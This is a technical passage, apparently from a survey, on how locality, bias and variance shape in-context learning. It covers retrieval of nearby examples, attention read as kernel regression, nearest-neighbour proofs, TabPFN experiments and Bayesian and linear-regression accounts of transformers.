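so α is 4/(d + 4), which exceeds 1/2 only for three features or fewer. With four or more, Theorem 5.2 no longer guarantees that the variance vanishes, although for an average of k labels it plainly does, since it falls in proportion to 1/k. The condition on influence is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

In *How Local Should a Learning Method Be?*, Zakai and Ritov (2008) reached a similar conclusion without that condition. They proved that every consistent method, meaning one whose expected error goes to zero for every distribution with bounded values, is very nearly local in the same sense, because replacing distant labels with labels from another distribution makes no difference in the limit. This includes methods that look global, such as suitably tuned support vector machines, which fit a single boundary to the whole dataset.

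But Zakai and Ritov also warned against too much locality. Nearest-neighbour methods are local in a stricter sense, because even extreme changes to distant labels almost never affect their predictions. Zakai and Ritov showed that this strictness limits performance, and suggested that support vector machines do better because they combine local behaviour with a constraint on the whole fit.

Retrieval removes distant examples instead of relabelling them, a case covered later by *Consistency and Localizability* (Zakai and Ritov, 2009). The paper showed that, in the limit, a consistent method gives nearly the same answer when it receives only the examples near the query, provided that the radius shrinks slowly enough. The proof also smooths the predictions slightly to exclude methods that behave erratically. So in the limit, selecting nearby examples neither harms nor helps a consistent method.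 It can help an inconsistent method, such as one whose bias stops falling.

They also found a set of distributions for which locality is unnecessary, those whose labels average zero overall. For example, a method could make a local estimate and then subtract the average of all the labels it received. With the full dataset, that average tends to zero, so subtracting it does no harm. With only the nearby examples, the average is close to the right answer, so subtracting it cancels the estimate.

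### Bias and variance in the first TabPFN

Nagler tested the theory on simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. Each example had five features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a label of 0 or 1. The true probability of a 1 was

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5)}{2}$$

which rises and falls like a wave as the sum of the features changes. Someone who ignored the features and predicted the overall share of 1s would always answer one half, for a squared bias of 0.125.

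For each context size, Nagler generated 500 datasets, ran the first version of TabPFN on them, and measured the squared bias and the variance over 100 queries. With the full context, the variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The bias fell until n was about 1,000 and then levelled off above zero. Beyond that size, TabPFN improved mainly because its variance kept falling, as it does for the window average with a fixed h.

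Bias can fall without locality if a predictor chooses among several rules, which may explain why it fell at all before that point. Nagler's example is a set of decision trees that each split the inputs at fixed points and average the labels between them. Each tree's bias is the same for any number of examples. But if the predictor weights the trees by how well they fit, minus a penalty for the number of splits, the weights shift towards the best trees as examples accumulate, and the overall bias approaches theirs. Nagler suggests that a transformer with several attention heads may do something similar, but only at context sizes like those in its training. This would fit the bias levelling off near 1,000 examples in a model trained on tables of at most 1,023 rows. The levelling-off should happen at a different number of examples in later versions, which were trained on larger tables.

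The remedy that Nagler tried needs no retraining. For each query, the program keeps only the k nearest examples and passes those to the same network. The number of neighbours followed the rule

$$k = \min\big(500,\ \lceil n^{4/(d+4)} \rceil\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The exponent comes from the theory of window averages. For a smooth rule, the best window width shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. The number of examples inside it is proportional to n times the width to the power d, which works out at $n^{4/(d+4)}$. With five features the exponent is 4/9, so the rule selects 22 neighbours when n is 1,000 and 60 when n is 10,000. The share of the pool falls from 2.2% to 0.6%, and the cap of 500 matters only above about 1.2 million examples.

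With this change, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 examples, and the variance was slightly higher than with the full context. Both results match the theory. However, the test covers only one true rule, a wave whose ups and downs largely cancel when averaged over the whole table, which favours local methods. The distance measure put them at a disadvantage, because the answer depended only on the sum of the features, but the nearest neighbours had to be close on all five. Comparing only the sums would have reduced the search from five dimensions to one, and the same formula without its cap would then have allowed 252 neighbours at n = 1,000 instead of 22.

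*TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) reports the same pattern on two real datasets, the standard benchmarks Adult and Bank. Longer contexts reduced TabPFN's variance while its bias levelled off. Choosing nearest neighbours as the context lowered the bias and raised the variance. Bagging, which averages the predictions from several random subsets of the examples, cut the variance and left the bias about the same. Averaging can therefore make predictions more stable without correcting an error they all share.

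### How neighbourhoods empty as features are added

Each added feature gives two examples another way to differ. If each of the 200 examples in the earlier pool has d features, all random between −1 and 1, then 31% of the pool lies within 0.31 of a query at the centre on any single feature. About 10% are that close on two features, and each further feature multiplies the share by 0.31 again.

The table shows how many of the 200 examples to expect within 0.31 of the query on every feature. It also shows how far the window must extend to include 62 examples again, and how many times larger the pool must be to halve the squared error of the best window average.

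| Features | Examples within 0.31 | Distance needed for 62 | Larger pool to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 0.31 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 19 | 0.56 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 11 times |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.94 | 64 times |

With 10 features, a window with enough examples to control the noise reaches 89% of the way to the edge on each feature, so it is barely local. A program can keep the window narrow and accept high variance, or widen it and accept high bias. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. It also shows in the formula for k, which, with 10,000 examples, selects 60 neighbours for 5 features, 5 for 20 features and only 2 for 100.

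The last column comes from the rate at which the best squared error falls, which for a smooth rule is

$$n^{-4/(d+4)}$$

Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, work with a more general version,

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

where s measures how smooth the true rule is, and an s of 2 gives the rate above. If smoothness is all that anyone knows about the rule, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. More smoothness helps a good deal. With five features, the exponent doubles from about 0.44 to 0.89 if s rises from 2 to 20.

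To benefit from the extra smoothness, a predictor has to fit a curve to the neighbours instead of averaging their labels. For example, suppose the query is at x = 1, the edge of the data on the original curve, where the true value is 1. With h at 0.31, all the neighbours lie to the left and have lower values, so their labels average only about 0.72. A straight line fitted to the same neighbours predicts about 0.98 on average. Its variance is four times as high, but the squared error still falls from about 0.085 to 0.033.

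Ching and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this local fitting in context and reach the best possible rate. In their construction, the early layers compute each example's distance from the query and turn it into a weight, which is zero outside a window around the query. Later layers compute the terms of a polynomial and fit it to the weighted examples by gradient descent. The number of parameters has to grow only with the logarithm of n, the number of examples. This doesn't contradict Nagler's finding that a fixed transformer's bias stops falling, because the window width and the number of layers here depend on n.

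In their simulations, with three features and 15 to 35 examples, a trained transformer had lower error than a standard local fit with a cubic polynomial. Its advantage probably came in part from training on the same kind of random curves used in the test. The settings for the cubic fit had to be chosen from a handful of examples.

The nearest examples clearly beat random ones in several of the text experiments, even though rates like these would seem to rule out retrieval by embedding, since embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers. This is probably because real inputs vary in far fewer ways than their embeddings have numbers. Ching and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Shen and colleagues that in-context learning can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the inputs lie on a surface of low dimension. A distance measure that ignores differences that don't affect the answer has a similar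 effect.

### Fitting a small model to the retrieved examples

In *A Statistical Perspective on Retrieval-Based Models*, Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2023) extended the bias-variance trade-off from averages to any model that learns from retrieved examples. They analysed a procedure that retrieves the examples within a radius r of the query, fits a simple model to only those examples, and uses it for that query alone. They assumed that the data may be complicated overall but simple in each neighbourhood, as a winding border looks almost straight up close.

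Their Theorem 3.7 bounds how much worse this can be than the best single model for the whole dataset. The bound consists of approximation error, which acts as bias, and generalisation error, which acts as variance. Approximation error covers how badly the simple model fits the neighbourhood and how much the neighbours differ from the query, and it typically grows with $r$. Generalisation error comes from fitting a model to a finite sample. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neighbours, and that number grows in proportion to $nr^d$.

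Both the radius and the flexibility of the local model therefore matter. A straight line can be determined from a few examples but fits only a small neighbourhood, while a neural network can cover a larger neighbourhood but needs more examples. If the data are simple in each neighbourhood, a small model with the right radius can match or beat a large model that has to fit the whole dataset.

The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. For local linear models with $n$ examples and $d$ features, the upper limit on the extra error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2d)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10 features, halving this limit takes about a million times as many examples. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the rate improves to $n^{-1/d}$, and halving the limit takes about a thousand times as many. The actual error may fall much faster than these limits.

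Basu and colleagues varied the number of retrieved examples on three classification tasks. The first used 10,000 artificial examples in 10 dimensions, grouped into clusters that each had a different straight boundary between classes. The second was to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, and the third was to sort the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet into 1,000 categories. In each task, accuracy was low with few retrieved examples, peaked at an intermediate number and fell again with many. The decline was steeper for linear models than for small neural networks, as the theory predicts.

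On ImageNet, a small network called MobileNet-V3 classified 65.80% of images correctly after ordinary training. Fine-tuning it separately for each query, on images retrieved for that query, raised accuracy to 82.78%. The best single model then published, which was much larger, reached 90.45%. Locality may not account for the whole gain, because the retrieval step used features from a separate model, ALIGN, that the ordinary MobileNet-V3 did not have. The team also ran each ImageNet experiment only once because of the cost.

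Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so none of these tests is in-context learning. Basu and colleagues also analysed a setting closer to in-context learning, in which a single model takes the query and its retrieved examples as input and outputs a prediction. They could prove a result only for kernel methods, which are older and mathematically simpler than transformers. Their guarantee requires the number of retrieved examples to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the training set's size. This requirement is mild, because the logarithm only doubles when the training set grows from a thousand examples to a million.

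They did not think that local learning could fully explain why retrieval works, citing Zakai and Ritov's point that a method with a global component can always improve on a purely local one. They therefore also considered a two-stage method that first learns a representation from the entire dataset and then fits a simple local model within it. This should help most where the pool has few examples near the query. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models* (Basu, Rawat and Zaheer, 2024), extends the theory to retrievers that learn their measure of distance from data.

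## How attention weights nearby examples more heavily

A retriever selects nearby examples before the model runs. A transformer can do something similar while it runs, because softmax attention can give nearby examples most of the weight. In the simplest case, an attention head outputs a form of weighted average that statisticians have used since 1964.

### Attention as a kernel average

Take one attention head that receives n examples and a query x. Suppose its value vectors contain only the labels, and the score of each example falls with its squared distance from the query:

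$$s_i = -c\,\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2$$

The positive number c is the scale of the scores. After softmax, the head outputs

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{-c\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-c\lVert x_j - x\rVert^2}}$$

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, also called a kernel average. A kernel is a function that turns distance into weight, and this one is the bell curve. Its width, or bandwidth, is

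$$h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2c}}$$

so making the scores four times larger halves the width of the neighbourhood. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the same relation in terms of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores. The bandwidth is its square root.

Real attention heads compute dot products instead of distances, but the two are related:

$$x_i \cdot x = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2 - \lVert x_i - x\rVert^2\big)$$

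The term for the query's length is the same for every example, so it cancels in the softmax. If all the examples also have the same length, the weights depend only on each example's distance from the query. Otherwise, longer vectors get extra weight regardless of their distance. For instance, if the query is at (1, 0), an example at (3, 1) has a dot product of 3 with it, while an example at (1, 0) has a dot product of 1. Most proofs in this area avoid the problem by placing all inputs on a sphere.

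Training also affects what counts as near. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that an ordinary kernel average uses geometric distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity using the labels.

The earlier curve shows the effect of the scale. The true rule was y = x², the query was 0, and the noise in the 200 labels had a standard deviation of 0.5. The table's second column gives the number of equally weighted examples that would produce the same variance.

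| Scale c | Equivalent number of examples | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.111 | 0.001 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 186 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 124 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 63 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 25 | under 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 8 | under 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

A scale of about 16 works best. At that scale, weights that fade with distance give the same error as the best sharp-cutoff window, which averaged 62 examples equally. The best scale would be about 48 on the steeper curve y = 4x², about 9 if the noise were twice as large, and about 40 with 2,000 examples.

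A language model has many attention heads and layers, so a single kernel average can only approximate its behaviour, though the approximation can be close. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that Han and colleagues reconstructed large language models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy. They theorise that in-context learning approaches kernel regression as the number of examples grows, which would explain why similar examples help.

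### How training sets the width

Someone who knows the curve and the noise can calculate the best scale, but a trained head uses the scale it learned in training. In *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) worked out what scale training should produce in a single softmax head.

In this setting, every training task has its own random function, and the head must predict the function's value at a query from n noisy examples. The tasks share only the noise level and a limit on how quickly the functions can change. This limit is the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number such that a function's values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them.

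Their Theorem 3.4 describes the weights that minimise the average squared error over such tasks. It assumes the following:

- The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, or over a sphere that a fixed linear transformation has stretched.
- The functions are either straight (they change at a constant rate in one random direction) or bent once, with a different slope on each side. No slope exceeds L.
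- The noise has variance σ², which is neither extremely small nor extremely large for the given n and L.
- The head computes its scores from the inputs alone, without the labels.

For the bent functions, the best scale then lies between constant multiples of

$$\left(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/(d+2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2/(d+2)}$$

The neighbourhood should therefore narrow when functions change faster or the context has more examples, and widen when labels are noisier, as on the curve. These effects are weak when there are many dimensions. With d = 5, doubling L raises the lower limit by 22% and the upper limit by 49%. Because the two limits differ, the theorem doesn't determine the exact width.

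In five-dimensional simulations, the learned scale changed in the predicted directions. The same was true for cosine waves, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A head trained this way predicts less accurately on functions that change at a different rate. If the new function changes faster, the neighbourhood is too wide and the predictions are biased. If it changes more slowly, the neighbourhood is too narrow and the head averages away too little noise. Theorem 3.5 gives a minimum error for each case. In the worked example, a head fixed at a scale of 16 would have 2.3 times the smallest possible error on y = 4x² and about twice the smallest on y = x²/10.

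In simulations, the shape of the functions mattered much less than their Lipschitz constant. Collins and colleagues tested attention heads on cosine waves with a constant of 1. A head trained only on straight functions with the same constant did well, while heads trained on cosine waves with constants of 0.1 and 10 did badly.

### Which directions count, and why softmax is needed

Inputs often differ in ways that have nothing to do with the answer, as in the earlier TabPFN simulation.

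Collins and colleagues proved that a softmax head can learn to ignore differences between inputs that don't affect the label. Their Theorem 4.4 covers linear functions that depend on only k of the d directions in the input. For these functions, the best weights among symmetric matrices of limited size compute scores from those k directions alone, so two examples can be far apart in every other direction and still count as close. The proof requires either noiseless labels or a context of just two examples, so it is narrower than the result about width. In simulations with 10 dimensions, of which 2 mattered, heads with 50 slightly noisy examples also learned the right directions, including for quadratic functions and cosine waves.

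Linear attention, which many theoretical papers study because it is easier to analyse, can't adjust its neighbourhood in this way. It uses the scores as weights, without the exponential or the division by the total. If two examples have scores of 2 and 1, doubling the scale makes them 4 and 2, and the first still has twice the weight of the second. With softmax, the same doubling raises the ratio from 2.7 to 7.4. Collins and colleagues proved that a single linear head's error on the bent functions is at least a constant times L², whatever its parameters and however many examples it has. The softmax head's error shrinks as examples are added in both training and testing.

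### Learning to copy the nearest label

If the scale grows without limit, all the weight goes to the closest example and the head copies its label, which is the one-nearest-neighbour rule. Li, Cao and colleagues proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) that ordinary training can produce this rule.

They placed the inputs at random on a sphere and gave each example a random label of 1 or −1 that was unrelated to its position. The right answer for a query was, by definition, the label of the closest example. The model was a single softmax head whose value matrix stayed fixed, so it always output a weighted average of labels. The proof then goes as follows:

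1. The sphere looks the same from every direction and the labels are unrelated to position, so training has no reason to prefer one direction over another. If most of the weights start at zero, only two numbers ever change. One is the scale of the scores between inputs. The other is a penalty that stops the query from attending to itself, since its own label is still blank.
2. The error is not a simple bowl-shaped function of these two numbers, so standard results don't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the minimum. Li, Cao and colleagues instead bounded how much each number changes per step.
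3. Both numbers grow without limit, and the penalty stays ahead of the scale.
4. The weight on the closest example therefore approaches one, and the training error approaches zero.

A related theorem covers new data on the sphere with a different arrangement of inputs and labels. The trained head still behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule if every example whose label differs from the closest example's is farther away by a clear margin. A smaller margin requires a larger scale. For the closest of 1,000 examples to get 99% of the weight, a scale of about 115 is enough if the squared distance to every other example is at least 0.1 greater. If the difference is only 0.01, the scale must be about 1,150.

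Simulations with 16 to 64 examples supported the theory, even with random starting weights. Training took longer with more examples or more dimensions. The error fell much faster on test data with a margin of 0.1 than on the training data, because the training data had no such margin.

The proof shows that attention can learn to copy the nearest example's label, but copying is often a bad rule. It works in this task only because the task defines the answer as the nearest label. When labels are noisy, a prediction based on a single neighbour has high variance, and Collins and colleagues' result implies that training would spread attention over a wider neighbourhood.

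Taking a majority vote among several neighbours is harder for attention than copying one neighbour. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, proved that no one-layer transformer of this type with fixed, finite weights can always reproduce the vote of the K nearest neighbours in a single pass. The result covers every odd K from 3 up to two fewer than the number of examples, and it holds even when the distances to the query are clearly different.

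Suppose the closest example is labelled "yes", at a squared distance of 0.1, and the next two are labelled "no", at 0.5 and 0.6. Another 97 examples, all labelled "yes", are at about 2. A majority vote of the three nearest examples gives "no", but attention weighting gives "yes" at every scale. With a scale above about 1.6, the closest example outweighs the two "no" examples, and with a smaller scale, the 97 distant examples outweigh them.

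The same layer can do this in several steps. In Wu and Cao's construction, it finds the closest example, outputs an intermediate result that masks that example, and then finds the next closest. This is a simple form of chain of thought, which means producing intermediate results before the answer. Wu and Cao also proved that gradient descent can learn this procedure in a simplified training setup. For noisy numerical labels, however, an equal vote has no special advantage. On the worked curve, the kernel average was as accurate as the best window.

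### Why distant examples keep some weight

Nagler analysed what happens when the weights stay fixed and the number of examples grows. Theorems 6.2 and 6.3 cover a transformer with one attention layer, any number of heads, bounded inputs and finite weights.

Under these conditions, the scores are bounded. If they all lie between −2 and 2, for example, one weight can be at most e⁴, or about 55, times another. No example among 10,000 can then have more than about 0.5% of the total weight. This is why the variance vanishes in Theorem 6.2.

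The same limit on scores keeps distant examples from disappearing. By Theorem 6.3, the average prediction approaches a fixed value as n grows. To compute this value, each head in effect averages over a tilted version of the data:

$$g(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)}}{\mathbb{E}_{V\sim p}\big[e^{s(V)}\big]}\; p(v)$$

Here p(v) is how common examples like v are in the data, and s(v) is the head's score for v. The tilt gives high-scoring examples more weight and low-scoring ones less, but every possible example keeps some weight. Changing the labels of distant examples can therefore change the prediction even in the limit. This violates the locality that a predictor needs for its bias to vanish over a rich class of rules.

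How much this matters depends on the scale. On the worked curve, examples more than 0.5 from the query get 38% of the weight at a scale of 1 but only 0.5% at a scale of 16, regardless of how many examples there are. As examples are added at a scale of 16, the prediction settles at about 0.03 instead of 0. With 20,000 examples, the squared error is about 0.0010, almost all of it bias. Raising the scale to 100 would reduce the error to about 0.00012. Nagler also notes that later parts of the network might turn the heads' averages into a good prediction, so the theorem doesn't imply that the remaining bias is large.

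The nearest-neighbour proof and Nagler's theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Li, Cao and colleagues fix the number of examples and let training increase the scale without limit, so any difference in distance eventually produces an overwhelming difference in weight. Nagler fixes the scale and lets the number of examples increase, so the distant examples keep the same total share of the weight however many there are.

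Any model in actual use has finite weights, so Nagler's assumption is the realistic one for a context that keeps growing. But a finite scale can still be large enough for a context of a given size. To keep reducing the bias, the scale would have to rise with the number of examples. For a smooth rule in d dimensions, the classical bandwidth implies a scale proportional to

$$n^{2/(d+4)}$$

A standard transformer doesn't adapt its effective bandwidth to the context length, because it divides the attention scores by the same number at every length. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* cites recent designs that do. Retrieval avoids the problem by removing the distant examples.

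### When weight should not depend on the query

The scale of the scores is also central in *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning* (Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026). But here the context is a list of unlabelled numbers, and the model must estimate the centre of the distribution they came from, so there is no query for the examples to be near.

The best method depends on the distribution, which the model isn't given. The average of all the numbers is best for a bell curve. The midpoint between the largest and smallest numbers is best for a uniform distribution, where every value in a range is equally likely. With 100 numbers from a uniform distribution, the expected squared error of the midpoint is about 17 times smaller than that of the average.

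Each head weights a number x in proportion to

$$e^{\lambda x}$$

where λ is the scale. At λ = 0, the head outputs the plain average. A large positive λ selects the largest number and a large negative λ selects the smallest, so averaging two such heads gives the midpoint. In the network that Eppert and colleagues analysed, two pairs of heads make estimates, and further heads detect the shape of the distribution so that a gate can choose between them.

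They proved that training adjusts the scales as the task requires, moving the scale for the bell curve towards zero and increasing the scale for the uniform distribution almost in proportion to the number of values in the context. In the proof, the gate is trained before the scales, but training both together gave the same pattern in experiments with 150 numbers per context. A network with several scales can therefore switch between them according to its context, which the single head in Collins and colleagues' analysis could not do.

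The trained scales stay fixed when the model receives a longer context. For the uniform distribution, the upper bound on the error then includes a term that depends only on the context length in training, so the bound eventually stops falling as the context grows. The actual error may continue to fall, but the bound is consistent with Nagler's finding that more examples can't fully make up for a scale suited to fewer.

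### Language models against simple classifiers

These proofs concern one or two layers, but a language model has dozens. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) therefore compared the outputs of three language models with those of simple classifiers that used the same examples. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, all from 2024 or earlier.

Two classifiers labeled each text using up to 30 solved examples whose embeddings were nearest to the text's. One took a majority vote among the examples' labels. The other was logistic regression, a linear model that represents methods based on gradient descent. Several earlier papers had proposed that in-context learning works like gradient descent inside the network.

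The table gives results with 10 examples. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they match no more often than chance. The kappa values come from 50 texts per dataset.

| Task | Neighbours, % correct | Logistic regression, % correct | GPT-4o-mini, % correct | GPT's agreement with neighbours | GPT's agreement with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
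| News topic (4 labels) | 88 | 88 | 89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| News category (10 labels) | 82 | 83 | 87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Human or AI author | 59 | 58 | 58 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Offensive prompt | 78 | 78 | 78 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Film review sentiment | 72 | 73 | 92 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Tweet sentiment | 46 | 56 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same answers as both classifiers on the two news tasks. On the task about human and AI authors, it was about as accurate as they were but agreed with them barely more often than chance, so similar accuracy doesn't imply a similar method.

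Narnoli and Surdeanu concluded that the language models resemble nearest neighbours slightly more than logistic regression, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4o-mini's agreement was 0.49 with nearest neighbours and 0.48 with logistic regression, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 for Llama and 0.37 and 0.35 for Qwen. The logistic regression also used TF-IDF word weights instead of embeddings, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Narnoli and Surdeanu note that a more flexible classifier trained by gradient descent might match the models better.

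The explanations based on local weighting and gradient descent also overlap. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) found that a softmax attention layer trained on classification performs a step of kernel gradient descent, in which an example's influence decreases with its distance from the query.

Agreement between the language models and the classifiers tended to be higher when the examples were more relevant. Narnoli and Surdeanu had a person judge whether each retrieved example was relevant to its text. Across the six datasets, the share of relevant examples correlated with the agreement between GPT-4o-mini and the neighbours, at 0.73 with 10 examples and 0.80 with 20. With only six datasets, even 0.80 is just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

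The language models could still do well when the examples were poor. For tweet sentiment, the person judged only 21% of the 10 examples relevant, yet GPT-4o-mini was right 70% of the time, compared with 46% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute this to knowledge from the models' training, which the simple classifiers lack.

To test this explanation, they compared each model's answers with 10 poor examples and with none. If poor examples have no effect, the two sets of answers should match. GPT-4o-mini's answers mostly matched, with agreement of at least 0.60 on five of the six tasks but only 0.13 on tweet sentiment. Llama reached 0.60 on one task and Qwen on two. On the task about human and AI authors, agreement was 0.09 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen, so the poor examples changed many of their answers.

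## When distant examples help as much as near ones

Distant examples can be as useful as near ones when the model mainly needs the examples to identify the task. An example can show what the task is, which helps with every query, however different the query is from the example. It can also show what the answer is for similar inputs, but this helps less as queries get farther from the example.

Suppose a prompt translates three English words into Indonesian and ends with a fourth:

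> dog anjing, cat kucing, lion singa, elephant

The examples show the target language, Indonesian, and the format, a single word with no explanation. None of them contains the Indonesian word for elephant, "gajah", so that has to come from the model's training.

Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *How In-Context Learning Emerges from Training on Unstructured Data*, gave this prompt to ChatGPT 3.5, which translated "elephant" and "tiger" correctly but failed on "soon" and "main". It followed "main" with "bola", apparently no longer treating "main" as English, since "main bola" is Indonesian for playing football. The test covered only four words, and the model is long out of date. But the result illustrates an ambiguity, because three animal examples fit both the task of translating any word and the narrower task of translating animal names.

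Even a simple model can choose between tasks. Wibisono and Wang analysed continuous bag of words, a method from before transformers that predicts a word from the other words in its sentence and ignores their order. Suppose each training sentence mentions either two countries with their capitals or two countries with their currencies. They proved that, after a few country–capital pairs and a new country, such a model gives the new country's capital a higher probability than its currency. The example pairs indicate that the answer should be a capital, because capitals appear alongside other capitals in training, and the model has already learned from training which capital belongs to the new country.

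### A straight line through all 200 examples

Distant examples can also help with a rule that is new to the model, provided that the same simple rule holds everywhere. Here, the 200 examples are again spaced evenly from −1 to 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, but the true rule is a straight line instead of the earlier curve. A learner that fits a straight line then makes predictions with no bias, whichever examples it uses, so only the variance matters.

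For m examples placed evenly around the query at x = 0, the variance of the fitted line at the query is 0.25/m. The variance of its slope is

$$\frac{0.25}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Distant examples are especially valuable because an example's contribution to the slope is proportional to the square of its distance. One example at a distance of 1 contributes as much as 100 examples at a distance of 0.1.

| Variance of | All 200 examples | Nearest 62 |
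|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the centre, x = 0 | 0.00125 | 0.0040 |
| Slope, from the examples around x = 0 | 0.0037 | 0.126 |
| Prediction at the edge, x = 1 | 0.0050 | 0.016 |

Using only the 62 nearest examples worked best on the curve y = x², but here it triples the error at the centre and makes the variance of the slope about 34 times higher than using all 200 examples. Leaving out distant examples limits the error when the learner's assumptions are wrong, but it discards useful data when they are right.

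The examples are often not enough to determine which case applies. Suppose the true function is a line plus a slight bend, ax². Fitting a line to all 200 examples beats using the nearest 62 only if a is below about 0.16, so that the bend adds at most 0.16 to the line, a third of the noise in a single label. But an estimate of a from all 200 examples has a standard error of about 0.12, so a bend large enough to make the nearest 62 the better choice could easily go undetected.

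### Narrowing down the task

In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model starts with many possible tasks and uses the examples to narrow them down. The formula for TabPFN-style networks works this way, and *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to language models.

They assume that each training document has a hidden theme, or concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts the next word well must infer the concept from the text so far. The same inference works on a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The first two sentences make the biography concept likely, and under that concept the next word is "Polish".

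Let θ* be the right task and θ a rival. After n examples, the probability of the rival relative to the right task is roughly

$$\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(O_i \mid \theta)}{p(O_i \mid \theta^*)}$$

where $O_i$ is the i-th example, including its answer. If every example is half as probable under the rival as under the right task, ten examples reduce the rival's relative probability by a factor of 1,024. The distance between an example and the query appears nowhere in this product. Einstein's nationality is evidence about the task whether the query is another physicist or a footballer.

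Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, if the right task can be distinguished from every other candidate. This requires each example to provide more information about the task than the prompt's odd format obscures. The format is odd because a prompt can jump from "German" at the end of one example to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next, which ordinary documents rarely do. Longer examples help because their inputs also contain clues about the task.

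The proof assumes that the training data included the right task and that the model learned the training distribution perfectly. It also treats documents as the output of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes step by step. Small transformers trained on artificial text of this type did learn in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Real text is much messier, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still builds on the same description of in-context learning as inference over concepts acquired in pretraining.

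Whether a Bayesian predictor relies mainly on nearby examples depends on which tasks its prior includes. If the tasks are all straight lines, it uses every label, but if they include curves that can bend anywhere, distant labels provide little information.

### Transformers that learn linear rules

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer from scratch only on linear rules. Each training prompt used a new random rule, in which the label was a weighted sum of 20 input features without noise. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, solves this problem exactly with 20 or more examples. Averaging the labels of the nearest neighbours did far worse than either method.

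Memorization of the training rules can't explain this result. The transformer was trained on 32 million rules, but predicting with even the one closest to a new rule would give an error of about 0.2.

In another test, Garg and colleagues placed the examples far from the query. They picked a random sign for each feature and gave every example those signs. The query's signs were chosen independently, so it almost always lay in a different region from the examples. The transformer's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40. The mismatch raised the error to three to seven times its usual level, but a nearest-neighbour search would have done much worse.

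Distant examples still have to vary in directions relevant to the query. When the query was at right angles to all the examples, they contained no information about it, and the transformer correctly predicted a value close to 0, with an error of about 1. Similarly, 200 examples at a single value of x would give no information about the slope of a line.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared a similar transformer's predictions with those of several standard methods, on rules with eight features. Without noise, its predictions almost coincided with least squares and agreed much less with averages of the three nearest neighbours. With noisy labels, they came closest to the Bayesian solution, known as ridge regression, which estimates the rule's weights as

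$$\hat w = \Big(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here X contains the examples' inputs and Y their labels, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ² is the variance of the weights across tasks. The second term, which contains the identity matrix I, pulls the estimate towards zero when labels are noisy. The formula doesn't include the query, because the method estimates one rule from all the examples and then applies it to the query. A kernel average instead reweights the examples for every query.

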